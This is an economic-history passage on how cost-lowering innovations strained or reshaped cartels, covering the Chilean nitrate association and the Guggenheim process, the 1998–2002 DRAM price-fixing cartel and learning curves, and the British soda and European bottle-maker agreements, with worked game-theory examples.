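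The producers formed a new association in 1919. Soto Cárdenas (1998), in *Influencia británica en el salitre*, reconstructs its last years from British diplomatic and business archives. The association sold its members' nitrate jointly, at a worldwide price it fixed a year in advance. By 1927 it was dividing these sales among members in proportion to their productive capacity, and members with large plants could buy quotas from those with small ones.

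Tradable quotas give an innovator a way to grow without leaving the cartel. In the worked example, suppose firm A's unit cost has fallen to 10 while firm B's is still 40. At the cartel price of 70, the right to sell one more unit is worth 60 to A and 30 to B, so both gain if A buys quota from B at any price between 30 and 60 per unit.

Trading quotas may still not keep A in the cartel. If A bought all of B's quota for 450, the least B would accept, A would earn 1,350 a period, less than the 1,600 it would earn under Cournot competition. Trading quotas works better when the cost advantage is smaller.

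J. O. Herrera, who chaired the Pan de Azúcar company, complained in 1926 that the system encouraged firms to install unnecessary machinery to justify their quotas. The system also guaranteed sales to high-cost producers that had not modernized, many of them British.

### Warm water instead of boiling

Almost all the plants used the Shanks process, which the engineer James Humberstone had adapted from a British method of refining soda. Workers blasted the caliche out of the ground and selected the richest pieces by hand. The plants crushed these and boiled them in water at about 105°C to dissolve the nitrate, which then crystallized as the liquid cooled.

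The process had changed little in forty years. A 1924 American government study by Bain and Mulliken found that it recovered about 65% of the nitrate in the ore. Between 60% and 85% of the material in the tanks was waste, which absorbed heat and carried off some of the nitrate. Fuel made up about half the cost of treating the ore.

The Guggenheims had run the Chuquicamata copper mine in Chile, which treated 20,000 tons of poor ore a day. Their engineer E. A. Cappelen-Smith applied the same approach to nitrate. Mechanical shovels dug up the caliche with little sorting, and water at 40°C or less in large tanks dissolved the nitrate but left most other salts behind. Refrigeration then made the nitrate crystallize. Waste heat from the plant's oil engines helped power the system.

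| | Shanks process | Guggenheim process |
|---|---|---|
| Temperature of the solution | about 105°C | 40°C or less |
| Poorest ore worth treating | about 14% nitrate | 7–8% nitrate |
| Nitrate recovered from the ore | 55–65% | about 90% |
| Labor cost | 45–50% of production cost | 75% lower (claimed) |
| Fuel cost | about half of treatment cost | 72% lower (claimed) |

The ore grades come from Album Desierto's *Oficina María Elena* and Time's *Nitrate Trust* (about 1930), which also gives the claimed savings. At these grades and recovery rates, the Shanks process needed about 11 to 13 tons of its poorest usable ore for each ton of nitrate, and the Guggenheim process about 14 to 16. The Guggenheims' higher recovery rate therefore made up for most of the disadvantage of using ore about half as rich.

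If the claim about labor was right, the labor saving alone would have cut production costs by more than a third. In the worked example, a 25% cut in costs was enough to make firm A leave its cartel, even under price competition.

But the new plants were expensive. One that the Guggenheims designed in 1929 was to cost £4.5 million and produce up to 540,000 tons a year. At 6.5%, the rate another nitrate company was paying at the time, interest would come to about 11 shillings a ton at full output and 22 shillings at half. The net saving therefore depended on how much the plant could sell.

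The Guggenheim process also depended on the site. H. W. Morrison, who chaired the Santa Catalina company, pointed out that mechanical shovels needed even ground, while decades of mining had torn up the old fields of Tarapacá province. One British company responded with a different process, which sprayed water over the caliche and used the sun to evaporate the water. Its supporters said it cost about as little as the Guggenheims' method, and it could use the existing Shanks plants for the final stage.

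### What the Guggenheims asked for

The Guggenheims wanted to reorganize the whole industry around their process. In 1919 they proposed to Gibbs, the leading British nitrate merchant, merging all the producers into a single company with the Chilean government's agreement. Gibbs called the plan "a castle in the air". The firm doubted that the process would save money and expected to lose much of its trade. It also feared that an American-Chilean monopoly would give other countries one more reason to make substitutes.

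Cappelen-Smith offered the process to the association in 1921. The members objected to committing themselves for twenty years to a method they knew almost nothing about, at a price they estimated to be £1.75 million a year.

The Guggenheims then bought nitrate land of their own, acquiring the Coya Norte field from the government in 1924 and the neighboring Anglo-Chilean company in 1925. Their first plant on this land, María Elena, opened in November 1926. *Rich beyond the Dreams of Avarice* (O'Brien 1989) describes how they had used new technology and good relations with governments in the same way when they moved from Mexican silver to Chilean copper.

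In March 1927 the Guggenheims made the association a more generous offer. They would raise the money for new plants and take a minority of the shares, while the existing owners kept control and paid no cash for the patents. Only companies that had large reserves of caliche or were willing to combine their land could use the process.

Some members wanted to send their own experts to inspect it. Agustín Edwards, a former Chilean envoy to London speaking for the Guggenheims, refused. He said that costs varied from field to field and that the Guggenheims would share information only with seriously interested producers. The meeting ended without an agreement.

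This was partly the problem described earlier, in which a firm says its costs are low but its rivals can't check. ADM let its lysine competitors tour its plant, whereas the Guggenheims kept the association's experts out. But better information might not have been enough, because most of the British companies were small and had just lost money. They could hardly scrap their plants and build new ones even if the claims were true.

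The Guggenheims proposed mergers and licenses, and nothing in Soto Cárdenas's account of these proposals suggests they were fighting for a larger quota.

### Nitrogen from the air

The Haber-Bosch process, which German chemists developed shortly before the First World War, combines nitrogen from the air with hydrogen at high pressure to make ammonia. Factories can turn the ammonia into fertilizer or explosives. Chilean nitrate competed with this synthetic ammonia and with ammonium sulfate, a fertilizer that gasworks produced as a by-product.

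Chile supplied almost four-fifths of the world's nitrogen in the 1890s and still more than half in 1913, according to 1914-1918-online's *Nitrate Production in Latin America*. Time reports that in 1927–28 Chile's nitrate contained 390,300 tons of nitrogen, while synthetic producers made 1,267,000 tons. Chile's share of the combined total was therefore about 24%.

Figures for 1929–30 in González Miranda and Lizama Gavilán (2021), *La COSACH y la crisis de la industria salitrera*, imply that Chile's share was about 16%, although the two counts may not cover the same products. Chile lost most of its share because other producers grew so fast. Its own exports were higher in 1929 than in 1911.

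Outsiders can make quotas useless even if no member's costs change. In the worked example, suppose A and B each still have a unit cost of 40 and a quota of 15, but outsiders start offering as much as anyone wants at 55. The cartel can no longer charge 70. If the members keep to their quotas, each earns (55 − 40) × 15 = 225.

At a price of 55, buyers want 45 units, so A and B could sell 22.5 units each and earn 337.50. They would get the same result by competing, and no agreement could improve on it, because selling less would only leave more sales to the outsiders.

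Chile's position was slightly better than this, because the synthetic producers could not yet supply everyone. In June 1926 the London nitrate firm Aikman reported that Chilean nitrate was meeting the demand left after the synthetic producers had sold all their output. The association could therefore still influence the price, but it lost more and more sales by doing so.

*El fin del ciclo de expansión del salitre en Chile* (González Miranda, Calderón Gajardo and Artaza Barrios, 2016) argues that the industry's expansion had already ended in the crisis of 1919 to 1922. It cites the permanent loss of the German market and the establishment of synthetic nitrate. At that time, the Guggenheims did not yet have a commercial plant.

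### The vote of April 1927

Makers of artificial fertilizer cut their prices by about 10% in the year before Aikman's report, while the association kept its price unchanged. Consumption of Chilean nitrate fell by 300,000 tons in the 1925–26 season, from about 2.4 million the season before. The gross profit of Lautaro, the largest producer, fell from £1,048,500 in 1925 to £75,851 in 1926.

The British vice-consul in Iquique thought the industry had reached a dead end. The producers would not lower their price, and the government would not lower its export tax of £2 10s a ton, which had taken about a third of the value of exports since 1880.

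On April 7, 1927, the members voted almost unanimously to end joint sales, and free sales began a week later. Soto Cárdenas presents this as a response to the crisis and to widespread criticism of how the association ran the trade. He attributes no role in the vote to the Guggenheims.

The timing is also evidence against the Guggenheims having caused the end of quota sales. Producers were discussing free sales by May 1926, six months before María Elena opened. In January 1927 the association, already expecting free sales to follow, offered to compensate buyers for unsold stocks. The Guggenheims did not make their new offer until March.

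They were also still small. María Elena could make at least 260,000 tons a year, about 11% of what Chile exported in 1927. The synthetic producers' output in 1927–28 contained roughly thirty times as much nitrogen as those 260,000 tons.

The Guggenheims had reason to welcome free sales. Most British producers disliked the change because they expected only low-cost firms to survive it. Some British officials suspected a plot. In March 1927, a Foreign Office official wrote that the Guggenheims wanted the export tax to stay so that the industry would fail and they could buy it for scrap. But according to *Chilean Nitrate Company (COSACH)*, an encyclopedia article, the Guggenheims later asked the government to abolish the tax.

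Competition from outsiders therefore explains the crisis and its timing much better than the Guggenheims do. The Guggenheims may have encouraged members to vote for free sales, or made some doubt that the old system had a future, but the record does not support the claim that they broke the association.

The quotas had also frustrated at least one efficient member unconnected to the Guggenheims. The Carmen company made a refined nitrate that sold quickly and at a higher price, but its quota was smaller than its capacity. It was the only British producer that accepted free sales without argument. The theory predicts this conflict between an efficient member and its quota, but one company's complaint can't explain a nearly unanimous vote.

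### From free sales to new agreements

Morrison had warned that, under free sales, unsold stocks of at least 1.5 million tons would leave even the lowest-cost producers without a profit. González Miranda's figures show that exports recovered, but not how much profit the producers made on them.

| Year | Nitrate exports (million tons) | Arrangement that began that year |
|---|---|---|
| 1919 | 0.92 | Producers' association |
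| 1927 | 2.38 | Free sales |
| 1929 | 2.90 | New association |
| 1931 | 1.43 | COSACH |

Exports rose by 22% between 1927 and 1929. Lower prices probably helped, but so did the recovery from an unusually bad year.

Free sales did not quickly eliminate the old plants. The Guggenheims' María Elena plant ran alongside the older producers, and in 1929 Lautaro still had 26 Shanks plants. That year the Guggenheims took control of Lautaro in return for building it a plant that used their process. They took their £100,000 fee as two million voting shares, enough to control a company with £8 million of capital. The new plant, Pedro de Valdivia, opened in 1931 with a capacity of 750,000 tons.

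The Guggenheims' two plants could then make about a million tons a year between them, equal to more than a third of Chile's 1929 exports. If the association had survived until then, the plants' low costs might well have made its quotas unworkable.

The government had meanwhile become much more involved. A 1927 law let the president intervene in nitrate sales and placed the producers' association under the finance ministry. The finance minister, Pablo Ramírez, negotiated with the German chemical industry over prices and sales.

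In June 1929 United Press Association's *Three Countries Rule World Nitrate Market* reported an agreement between British, Chilean and German producers. The Germans had led the price cuts, which a Berlin newspaper expected to save German farmers £1.25 million a year.

González Miranda and Lizama Gavilán consider the outcome of these talks bad for Chile, because Chile accepted the same price as a product that cost less to make and transport. But the talks at least included the firms that were taking Chile's customers, and an agreement among Chileans alone could no longer control the market.

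### COSACH

Ramírez and the Guggenheims also wanted to merge the Chilean producers into one company. Congress passed the necessary law in July 1930, and the Compañía de Salitre de Chile, known as COSACH, took over most of the industry in 1931. The state received half of COSACH's 30 million shares, and Anglo-Chilean and Lautaro, two companies the Guggenheims controlled, received 35%. In return, the government gave up its export tax and was to receive fixed payments for the first four years.

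COSACH controlled 95% of Chile's nitrate output, according to *Huge Nitrate Failure*, a 1933 newspaper report. *Disruptive Technologies, Financial Crisis and Political Shocks*, a conference paper on the Guggenheims' years in nitrate, says COSACH's founders hoped to monopolize exports and bargain with the synthetic producers from a stronger position.

The merger also made it possible, as quotas had not, to concentrate production in the two Guggenheim plants. COSACH could close many of the Shanks plants, whose owners would still receive part of the profit through their shares.

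But COSACH started with debts of 1,564 million pesos, more than half its nominal capital. It had to pay interest however much nitrate it sold, and the Great Depression had already begun. The company could not sell all the nitrate it produced in 1930–31, and by 1931 exports were less than half their 1929 level. A contemporary engineering study, *Compañía de Salitre de Chile*, warned that further consolidation could put more Chileans out of work and increase interest payments abroad.

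COSACH could not raise new capital, and its agreement with the synthetic producers lapsed. In January 1933 a new government announced that it would liquidate the company.

According to the conference paper, the Guggenheims' project almost completely collapsed because markets shrank and European synthetic producers competed with it, and COSACH ended because it failed to raise capital. The Guggenheims' process lowered the cost of working poor ore, but it also required expensive plants, which added to the industry's debts just before sales collapsed. The process helps to explain why the merged company was so fragile, but it explains much less about why Chile had lost its hold on the market.

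A new sales corporation took over nitrate marketing, under a plan that again gave producers quotas. *Fertilizer for Victory*, a paper on the wartime nitrate trade, notes that the industry had recovered by the start of the Second World War.

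## Memory chips: when producing more lowers future costs

Herbert Dow and the Guggenheims developed cheaper processes first and then looked for ways to sell more. Memory chip makers lower their costs by selling more, because the more chips of one kind a company has made, the less each new one costs. Economists call this learning by doing. A cartel that restricts output in such an industry also slows the fall in its members' costs, and a member that breaks the agreement gains lower costs as well as extra sales.

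From about 1998 to 2002, most of the big producers of DRAM (dynamic random access memory, the main working memory of personal computers) secretly coordinated their prices. The evidence suggests that the cartel worked less well on newer chips, which producers still had a lot to learn about making, but no member left after finding a better process.

### The learning curve

Making chips takes extreme precision and cleanliness. When a producer starts making a new chip, as much as 90% of its output can be defective, but with experience this can fall below 10%. If the cost of making a batch stays the same, the cost of each working chip falls by almost 90%.

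The usual formula for the learning curve is

c = c₁ × X^(−b),

where c is the unit cost, X is the number of units the firm has made so far, c₁ is the cost of the first unit and b measures how fast the firm learns. Each doubling of X multiplies the unit cost by 2^(−b).

Irwin and Klenow (1994), in *Learning-by-Doing Spillovers in the Semiconductor Industry*, studied DRAM shipments from 1974 to 1992 and found that each doubling of cumulative output lowered costs by 20% on average, which makes b about 0.32. Their main estimates for individual chips ranged from 10% to 27%. They had no cost data, so they inferred costs from prices and market shares by assuming Cournot competition.

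A firm that has made a million chips needs to make only another million for its next 20% saving, while one that has made 100 million needs to make another 100 million. Most of the learning therefore comes early. Experience with one generation of chips helped little with the next, so producers had to start learning again with each new generation, every two or three years.

*Process Innovation and Learning by Doing in Semiconductor Manufacturing* attributes the learning curve to deliberate efforts to reduce defects, rather than to production alone. A cartel member that holds back output can still spend money on engineering, but its engineers have fewer production runs to learn from.

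### How learning raises the gain from cheating

Suppose firms A and B from the worked example again have equal unit costs of 40 and quotas of 15. Each has made 100 units, and each doubling of a firm's own cumulative output lowers its unit cost by 20%. For simplicity, assume that learning stops after this period, so the firms keep the costs they have reached.

If both keep to their quotas, their unit costs fall to 38.24. If A makes 25 units instead, its own cost falls to 37.23. A earns 500 this period instead of 450, but under the Cournot competition that follows, it earns 452 a period, compared with 476 if it had kept to its quota.

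If A exceeds its quota, it therefore gains 50 once and loses 24 in every later period, so it needs a discount factor δ of at least about 0.67 to keep to the quota. If both firms' costs had fallen to 38.24 regardless of how much they produced, a δ of 0.52 would have been enough.

The next table repeats the calculation for an older product and a newer one. When A cheats, it makes 22.5, 25 and 27 units respectively.

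| Units each firm has made so far | A's later unit cost if it keeps to its quota | A's later unit cost if it cheats | δ that A needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 39.81 | 39.71 | 0.54 |
| 100 | 38.24 | 37.23 | 0.67 |
| 50 | 36.76 | 34.81 | none is enough |

If the firms have already made 1,000 units, they have so little left to learn that the required δ is almost the same as in the original example. If they have made only 50, cheating earns A more in both the first period and later ones. A makes 486 in the first period. After that, it makes 501 a period under competition, compared with 499 under its quota.

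Rivals' learning weakens this effect. Irwin and Klenow estimated that a chip maker learned about three times as much from a unit of its own output as from a unit of another firm's. If A and B learn from each other at that rate, the δ that A needs in the middle case falls from 0.67 to about 0.62, because A's extra output lowers B's costs too.

With learning by doing, the firms can start out identical, and one gains a cost advantage by breaking its quota. When A discovers a new process, by contrast, only A has a reason to leave the cartel, and its costs are lower whether it leaves or not.

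Each member then has a reason to raise output first. If B makes 25 units while A keeps to 15, A earns 300 this period and 410 in each later one, compared with 500 and 452 if A cheated instead. Even a member that would rather cooperate might expand early if it doubts that the others will limit their output. AI agents that improved by doing more work could have the same incentive.

Mookherjee and Ray (1991), however, found in *Collusive Market Structure Under Learning-By-Doing and Increasing Returns* that when firms compete on price, learning does not make it harder for a given number of them to share a market. As with a single invention, the punishment makes a large difference. If the other members can hold A's profit at zero after it cheats, whatever its costs, A gains nothing from the cost reduction it achieved by cheating.

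### The DRAM cartel

According to the European Commission's *Antitrust* (2010), the cartel ran from July 1998 to June 2002 and had ten members: Micron, Samsung, Hynix, Infineon, NEC, Hitachi, Mitsubishi, Toshiba, Elpida and Nanya. They exchanged secret information, mostly in pairs, and coordinated the prices they quoted to large computer makers. The Commission fined nine of them a total of €331 million. Micron paid nothing because it had reported the cartel.

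The American case covered a shorter period, beginning in April 1999. The Department of Justice's *Samsung Agrees to Plead Guilty and to Pay $300 Million Criminal Fine* (2005) lists Dell, Compaq, Hewlett-Packard, Apple, IBM and Gateway as the computer makers directly affected. The Department also charged Samsung with exchanging sales information to check that members kept to the agreed prices.

*Collusion Along the Learning Curve* (Asmat, 2016) is the most detailed study of the cartel's effects. Asmat reports that managers told their sales staff to compare price quotes with rivals, while senior executives met to discuss cutting supply. Asmat mentions no formal quotas, and the court evidence identifies no instances of cheating, so we have to infer from the companies' output whether they limited supply.

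The members raised prices together from the second quarter of 1999 to early 2001. From April to November 2001 they fought a price war meant to drive Hynix out of the market. Even during the war, executives at two other companies discussed whether Hynix would cut its supply if everyone else did. The price war failed because state-owned banks rescued Hynix, and the members fixed prices again until June 2002, when the Department of Justice issued a subpoena.

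Memory makers are facing similar accusations again. A lawsuit accusing Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron of restricting the supply of conventional DRAM can go ahead, according to LitNews' *Judge Refuses to Dismiss DRAM Supply Conspiracy Suit Against Samsung, SK Hynix* (2026).

### Old chips and new chips

Three generations of chips accounted for 93% of DRAM revenue during the cartel. The oldest held 16 megabits of data (16Mb), and the newer ones held 64Mb and 128Mb. If learning makes members more likely to break an agreement, members should have restricted output more for the 16Mb chip than for the other two.

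Asmat tested this with data on each company's quarterly shipments of each chip generation from 1997 to 2011. Asmat counts 11 cartel members, some named by the authorities and others in a private lawsuit, and treats the remaining producers as outsiders who competed throughout.

The method, difference-in-differences, compares the change in members' output between competitive and collusive periods with the change in outsiders' output. Asmat counts the war against Hynix as a competitive period. The estimates control for each firm's accumulated output, its move to the next generation of chips and worldwide shipments of personal computers.

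| Chip | Members' average market share, 1998–2002 | Estimated effect of collusion on members' output relative to outsiders' |
|---|---|---|
| 16Mb | 76% | 46% lower |
| 64Mb | 90% | 2% lower (not statistically significant) |
| 128Mb | 97% | 38% higher (not statistically significant) |

The margin of error is wide even for the oldest chip, where the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 11% to 67% lower. The difference between the 16Mb and 128Mb chips is much clearer. If the true effects were equal, the chance of a difference at least this large would be only about 0.5%. For the 16Mb and 64Mb chips, that chance is about 8%.

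When members hold back, outsiders have a reason to expand, which also widens the gap between them, so the 46% figure doesn't mean that members cut their output by almost half. If members' cuts and outsiders' expansion each accounted for half of the gap, total output of 16Mb chips fell by between 3.1% and 24.6%. An economist working for the buyers in a civil case estimated an industry-wide reduction of 0.8% to 13.6%.

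Prices followed a similar pattern. In the cartel's first phase, the price of the 16Mb chip rose to as much as 25% above its level in early 1999, while the two newer chips became cheaper. After the cartel ended, the 16Mb price fell and the prices of the newer chips rose. Asmat relies mainly on output because there are only ten quarterly prices for each chip during the collusive periods.

### What else could explain the pattern

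Demand for computers slumped after 2000, which could have reduced output without any collusion. But members and outsiders sold in the same market, so the slump would distort the comparison between them only if it hit one group harder. Asmat also controls for computer shipments, letting demand affect older and newer chips differently. The slump is a bigger problem for interpreting prices, because it overlapped with the war against Hynix and could also have pushed prices down.

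The normal life cycle of a chip is probably a more serious concern. Large, early producers tend to move on to newer chips while smaller companies are still expanding production of the old one. Most cartel members were such producers, so their output of 16Mb chips might have fallen relative to outsiders' even without an agreement. Asmat allows for this and finds no significant difference in trend between the two groups in 1997 and 1998, before the cartel began according to the American authorities.

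That check covers only the 16Mb and 64Mb chips, because the 128Mb chip was too new. Also, if the European Commission is right that the cartel began in July 1998, firms were already colluding during part of the supposedly competitive period, so the estimated effects are probably too small.

The evidence on the 128Mb chip is also thin because the comparison group is small. Only six outsiders made the chip, and together they had 3% of the market.

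If collusion was weaker on new chips, something other than members' temptation to cheat may explain it. Members might have agreed to expand quickly to stop outsiders from becoming established. Or senior executives might have had too few sales figures for a new chip to negotiate an agreement on output.

To distinguish these explanations, Asmat checked whether some members had overtaken others in output. The first companies to make a new chip usually remain its largest producers for several years, because they are further along the learning curve. A member that cheated might overtake larger producers.

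The correlation between the order in which companies entered and their later rank in output was 0.43 for the 128Mb chip, against 0.65 to 0.83 for the five other generations compared. This suggests that some members cheated on the cartel's agreement for the newest chip, but it isn't proof, because companies can overtake one another for other reasons and nobody has identified a member that cheated. There was no clear sign of cheating on the 64Mb chip.

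Samsung and the government agreed in the Department of Justice's *Plea Agreement* (2005) that the company had substantially added capacity and expanded output during the cartel, and that the members' attempts to slow price declines had varying success. Samsung's expansion fits the idea that members were reluctant to stop learning, but long-term demand for memory was also growing, which alone might have led the company to expand.

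Asmat also proves, in a model of two equal firms, that collusion on a new product requires more patience than collusion on an old one if the new product would initially be no more profitable than the old one under competition. When the cartel began, the 128Mb chip met this condition compared with the 16Mb chip, but the 64Mb chip did not. The result may still hold for the 64Mb chip, but the proof doesn't guarantee it.

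In the same model, firms can make collusion on a new chip easier by linking all their products in one agreement, so that cheating on the new chip also brings competition on the old ones and puts the cheater's secure profits there at risk. Firms then need less patience to collude on the new chip, but colluding on both chips still takes more patience than colluding on the old one alone.

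## Soda and bottles: agreements that survived a cheaper process

In the early 1890s British soda makers reached an agreement that covered several products at once, much like the linked agreements in Asmat's model of chip makers. One company could make soda more cheaply, its rivals earned good profits from a by-product, and the two sides agreed to stay mostly out of each other's lines of business. European bottle makers instead jointly bought the rights to a new machine in 1907.

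### Two ways to make soda

Soda, or sodium carbonate, was used to make soap, glass and paper. For most of the nineteenth century, British manufacturers made it by a process that Nicolas Leblanc patented in 1791. They heated salt with sulphuric acid, which produced the raw material for soda along with hydrogen chloride, a polluting gas. They later learned to turn this gas into chlorine, which they sold as bleaching powder.

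In the ammonia-soda process, carbon dioxide passes through salt water that contains ammonia. This produces solid sodium bicarbonate, which is heated to make soda. The Belgian chemist Ernest Solvay patented an efficient version in 1861, and Brunner, Mond & Co. brought it to Britain under licence in the early 1870s. The process made purer and cheaper soda but wasted the chlorine in the salt.

Townsend (1998), in *An Evaluation of Ferdinand Hurter's Contribution*, a thesis on a leading Leblanc chemist, compares what the two processes cost:

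| Year | Ammonia-soda (pounds sterling a ton) | Leblanc soda (pounds sterling a ton) | Advantage of ammonia-soda |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1872 | 7.40 | 9.58 | 23% |
| 1883 | 4.00 | 6.40 | 38% |
| 1894 | 2.94 | 3.20 | 8% |

The 1872 comparison relies on estimates by Brunner and Mond, who had an interest in making their process look good. But their estimates are consistent with the later growth of ammonia-soda, which rose from 8% of British soda output in 1880 to 38% in 1886 and 96% in 1900.

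In the worked example, a member leaves the cartel when its cost advantage exceeds 9% under Cournot competition or 25% under price competition. Brunner Mond's advantage in 1883 was well above both thresholds. The Leblanc makers then halved their costs, and by 1894 the advantage was slightly below 9%.

### What the two sides agreed

In November 1890 nearly all the Leblanc makers merged into the United Alkali Company (UAC), largely to defend themselves against ammonia-soda. The merger brought UAC a small ammonia-soda works, and the company considered switching to the new process entirely. As a first step, it made an agreement with Brunner Mond that set these yearly limits:

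| Product | Brunner Mond | UAC |
|---|---|---|
| Ammonia-soda | 165,000 tons | 15,000 tons |
| Chlorine | 3,600 tons | no limit reported |
| Caustic soda | none | no limit reported |

Brunner Mond had made 142,000 tons of soda in 1890, and its limit allowed it to grow by 16% from there. UAC's limit equalled what its works already made, so the agreement discouraged the Leblanc makers from adopting the cheaper process.

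In return, Brunner Mond stayed out of caustic soda, a stronger alkali. This was a valuable concession. Macrosty (1907), in *The Trust Movement in British Industry*, gives UAC's annual output at its formation as 180,000 tons of caustic soda, compared with 140,000 tons of soda ash, the ordinary commercial form of sodium carbonate.

The chlorine limit kept Brunner Mond small in its rivals' other main business. UAC made 132,000 tons of bleaching powder in 1891. At about 35% chlorine by weight, the powder contained some 46,000 tons of chlorine, roughly thirteen times what Brunner Mond could make.

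The worked example shows why a low-cost firm might accept such terms. Suppose firm A's unit cost falls from 40 to 25, about the gap between the two processes in 1883. A would earn 675 under its old quota of 15 but 900 under Cournot competition, so it should leave the cartel.

But suppose A and B agree on new quotas of 27.5 and 12 units. The price is then 60.5, compared with 55 under competition. A earns 976 and B earns 246, instead of 900 and 225. A sells a little less than under competition, but almost twice its old quota. Both firms will keep to the deal if their discount factor δ is at least about 0.46.

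Brunner Mond's limit was more like this second quota than the first. The two sides set it after the new process had proved successful, at a level above what the company was selling. Dow's contracts, by contrast, had held its bromide output far below its plant's capacity.

### Why Brunner Mond had little reason to fight

Bleaching powder made the Leblanc firms hard to drive out, and Townsend considers it the main reason they survived for so long. In 1886 they made 113,000 tons of bleaching powder and 136,000 tons of soda, or about 0.83 tons of bleaching powder for every ton of soda.

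The makers of bleaching powder had their own association, which restricted output for about six years. Macrosty reports that when it ended in December 1889, the price immediately fell by £2 a ton. That £2 was worth about £1.66 on each ton of Leblanc soda, more than two-thirds of the 1883 cost gap. As long as bleaching powder sold well, its makers could keep producing soda at prices that would otherwise have ruined them.

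Brunner Mond could also profit from its rivals' high costs. In 1883, it made soda for £4 a ton, while the Leblanc makers' cost was £6.40. A price that just covered the Leblanc cost would have earned Brunner Mond £2.40 a ton. Its actual margin was probably smaller, because the Leblanc makers also had income from bleaching powder and could accept less for their soda.

Brunner Mond paid a dividend of 30% in 1894, when UAC's ordinary shareholders received nothing, and between 30% and 35% in each year from 1901 to 1906. These dividends suggest that it had little to gain from a price war, though they don't prove that it deliberately kept prices high to protect weaker firms.

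Patents gave Brunner Mond only limited protection. Solvay's patent covered the absorption tower but not the chemical reaction, so other firms could make ammonia-soda with different equipment, though most did so less efficiently. If Brunner Mond had made Leblanc soda worthless through a price war, UAC would have had even more reason to switch processes.

Each side had already tried to enter the other's business. Between 1883 and 1886 Hurter worked on an ammonia process that would also yield hydrochloric acid for making bleaching powder. Ludwig Mond developed two ways of recovering chlorine from the waste of the Solvay process. Neither had much commercial success, but their work gave both sides reason to expect that a fight over soda would spread to other products.

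High prices and the fear of them also attracted new producers. The soap maker William Lever worried that UAC would become a monopoly, so he built his own soda ash and caustic soda plants. According to Middlewich Heritage (2022), another ammonia-soda works, Murgatroyd's, started up in January 1893 and reached its planned capacity in its second month. It made soda in batches, which was less efficient than Solvay's continuous process.

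Brunner Mond bought several of these smaller rivals. Macrosty lists Murgatroyd's soda business in 1895, the Cheshire Alkali and Salt Company in 1897 and Bowman, Thompson & Co. for £350,440 in 1900. *The Ammonia-Soda Process*, by the Salt Association, adds that Brunner Mond dismantled the Cheshire works and acquired its first bleaching powder plant with Bowman Thompson. The Salt Association's date of 1910 for the Bowman Thompson purchase must be too late, because Macrosty's book appeared in 1907.

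### The high-cost side outgrew its limit

The original limits on soda did not last long. Both companies were over their limits by 1892, unless they had already changed them. Brunner Mond made 167,000 tons of ammonia-soda that year and UAC made 20,000. The next year UAC opened a large ammonia-soda works at Fleetwood, and its output rose to 71,000 tons, almost five times its limit. Brunner Mond made 180,000 tons, 9% over its limit.

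It was mainly the firm with the old process that outgrew the agreement, by adopting the new process, although in theory we would expect the low-cost producer to break away first.

By 1894 the two companies were making more ammonia-soda than the market needed, and the *Chemical Trade Journal* complained that this had reduced the price "to a starvation rate". UAC still kept its place in the market, making between 25% and 32% as much ammonia-soda as Brunner Mond in the years from 1900 to 1923 for which Townsend gives figures. A continuing understanding between them could explain why the ratio changed so little, but both may simply have grown with demand. The soda case is therefore stronger evidence that a low-cost firm may choose to tolerate weaker rivals than it is that fixed limits can survive a new technology.

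A new process did break up an agreement on bleaching powder. By about 1898 German producers were using electricity to make chlorine from salt. They could extract 90% of the chlorine, compared with about 50% in the Leblanc process.

From 1900 British and Continental makers restricted output and controlled prices under an agreement they renewed every year. According to Macrosty, the Germans, who had a great deal of chlorine to sell, asked for a larger share of the trade at each renewal. The others agreed for 1901 and 1902. For 1903 the Germans wanted guaranteed exports to Britain, the exclusion of British makers from Germany and Switzerland, and the right to charge less than the British in Britain and the United States.

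The parties could not agree, and in late 1902 a large German firm cut its price to win the next year's contracts. The average British export price fell from £6.14 a ton in 1902 to £3.89 in 1903. Yearly renewals had let the growing producers win a larger share without leaving the agreement, but their partners could not count on any settlement lasting. In the summer of 1903 the makers reached a new arrangement that brought prices back up from about £2 a ton to £4 or £5, and they seem to have controlled production for at least the next two years.

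### The bottle makers buy a machine

The Owens machine posed a different problem for European bottle makers because its inventor was not a member of their cartel. According to British Glass' *The Centenary Of The First Automatic Bottle-Making Machine*, Michael Owens conceived the machine in 1898 while managing a glass factory in Toledo, Ohio. Earlier machines needed several workers, including a skilled gatherer to feed them molten glass, but the Owens machine sucked up the glass itself. FOHBC (2010), a history by a federation of bottle collectors, reports that the Owens Bottle Machine Company was formed in 1903 mainly to build and license the machine.

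A German company made bottles in Dresden and at Neusattl in Bohemia. In its annual report for 1907, *Bericht des Vorstandes*, its directors wrote that machine-made bottles cost no more than handmade ones and that large buyers preferred them because they were stronger. The directors feared that the invention could create powerful competitors at home and abroad.

The producers responded by forming a European association, made up of national associations. It bought the Owens patents for every country except the United States, Mexico, Canada, Japan and China. The purchase included a competing factory in Manchester that the Americans had built to make bottles by machine.

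Members shared the cost in proportion to their output of bottles. The Dresden company expected its share to be about 2 million marks, including interest and expenses, payable over at most ten years. If it paid in ten equal instalments, each would be about 1.3% of its 1907 sales. Selling the patents in countries outside the association would reduce the bill.

The directors could state the amount of their contribution in advance, which suggests that it was a fixed sum and would not rise with each bottle made by machine. The company had started preparing its Dresden works for one Owens machine. An annual report written so soon after the purchase is good evidence of how the members shared its cost, but it can't show how well they later controlled the machines' use.

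Suppose that, in the worked example, an outside inventor with a unit cost of 30 enters as a third firm, while A and B still have unit costs of 40. Under Cournot competition, the inventor earns 506 and A and B earn 156 each, down from 450 each in their cartel.

A and B could instead buy the invention together and keep the inventor out of the market. With unit costs of 30, they would earn most by making 17.5 units each and selling at 65, for a profit of 612.50 each before paying for the invention. Together they would be 912.50 a period better off than if the inventor had entered. Any payment equivalent to between 506 and 912 a period would therefore benefit all three.

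If A alone bought the invention, it would again have reason to leave its old quota. When both firms have it, neither gains an advantage over the other. Each would earn 544 by competing and 612.50 by colluding, and the δ needed to sustain the agreement is 0.53, the same as before the invention.

The old quotas are not ideal even under joint ownership. If A and B kept making 15 units each, the required δ would rise to 0.74 because cheating has become more profitable. But both firms want the same change to their quotas, so they have much less to argue about than when only one firm's costs fall.

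The Europeans could buy the machine together because the Owens company sold it. Dow and Brunner Mond made their products themselves, so the other producers could not share in their advantage as easily. A joint purchase also has to come early, because once one member has installed the machine and expanded, the others must offer that member enough to give up its lead.

### How a licence can support a cartel

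An innovator inside a cartel can also share its process by licensing it. Lin (1996), in *Fixed-Fee Licensing of Innovations and Collusion*, shows that licensing for a fixed fee can help the firms collude, because it makes the licensee better able to punish the innovator for breaking the agreement.

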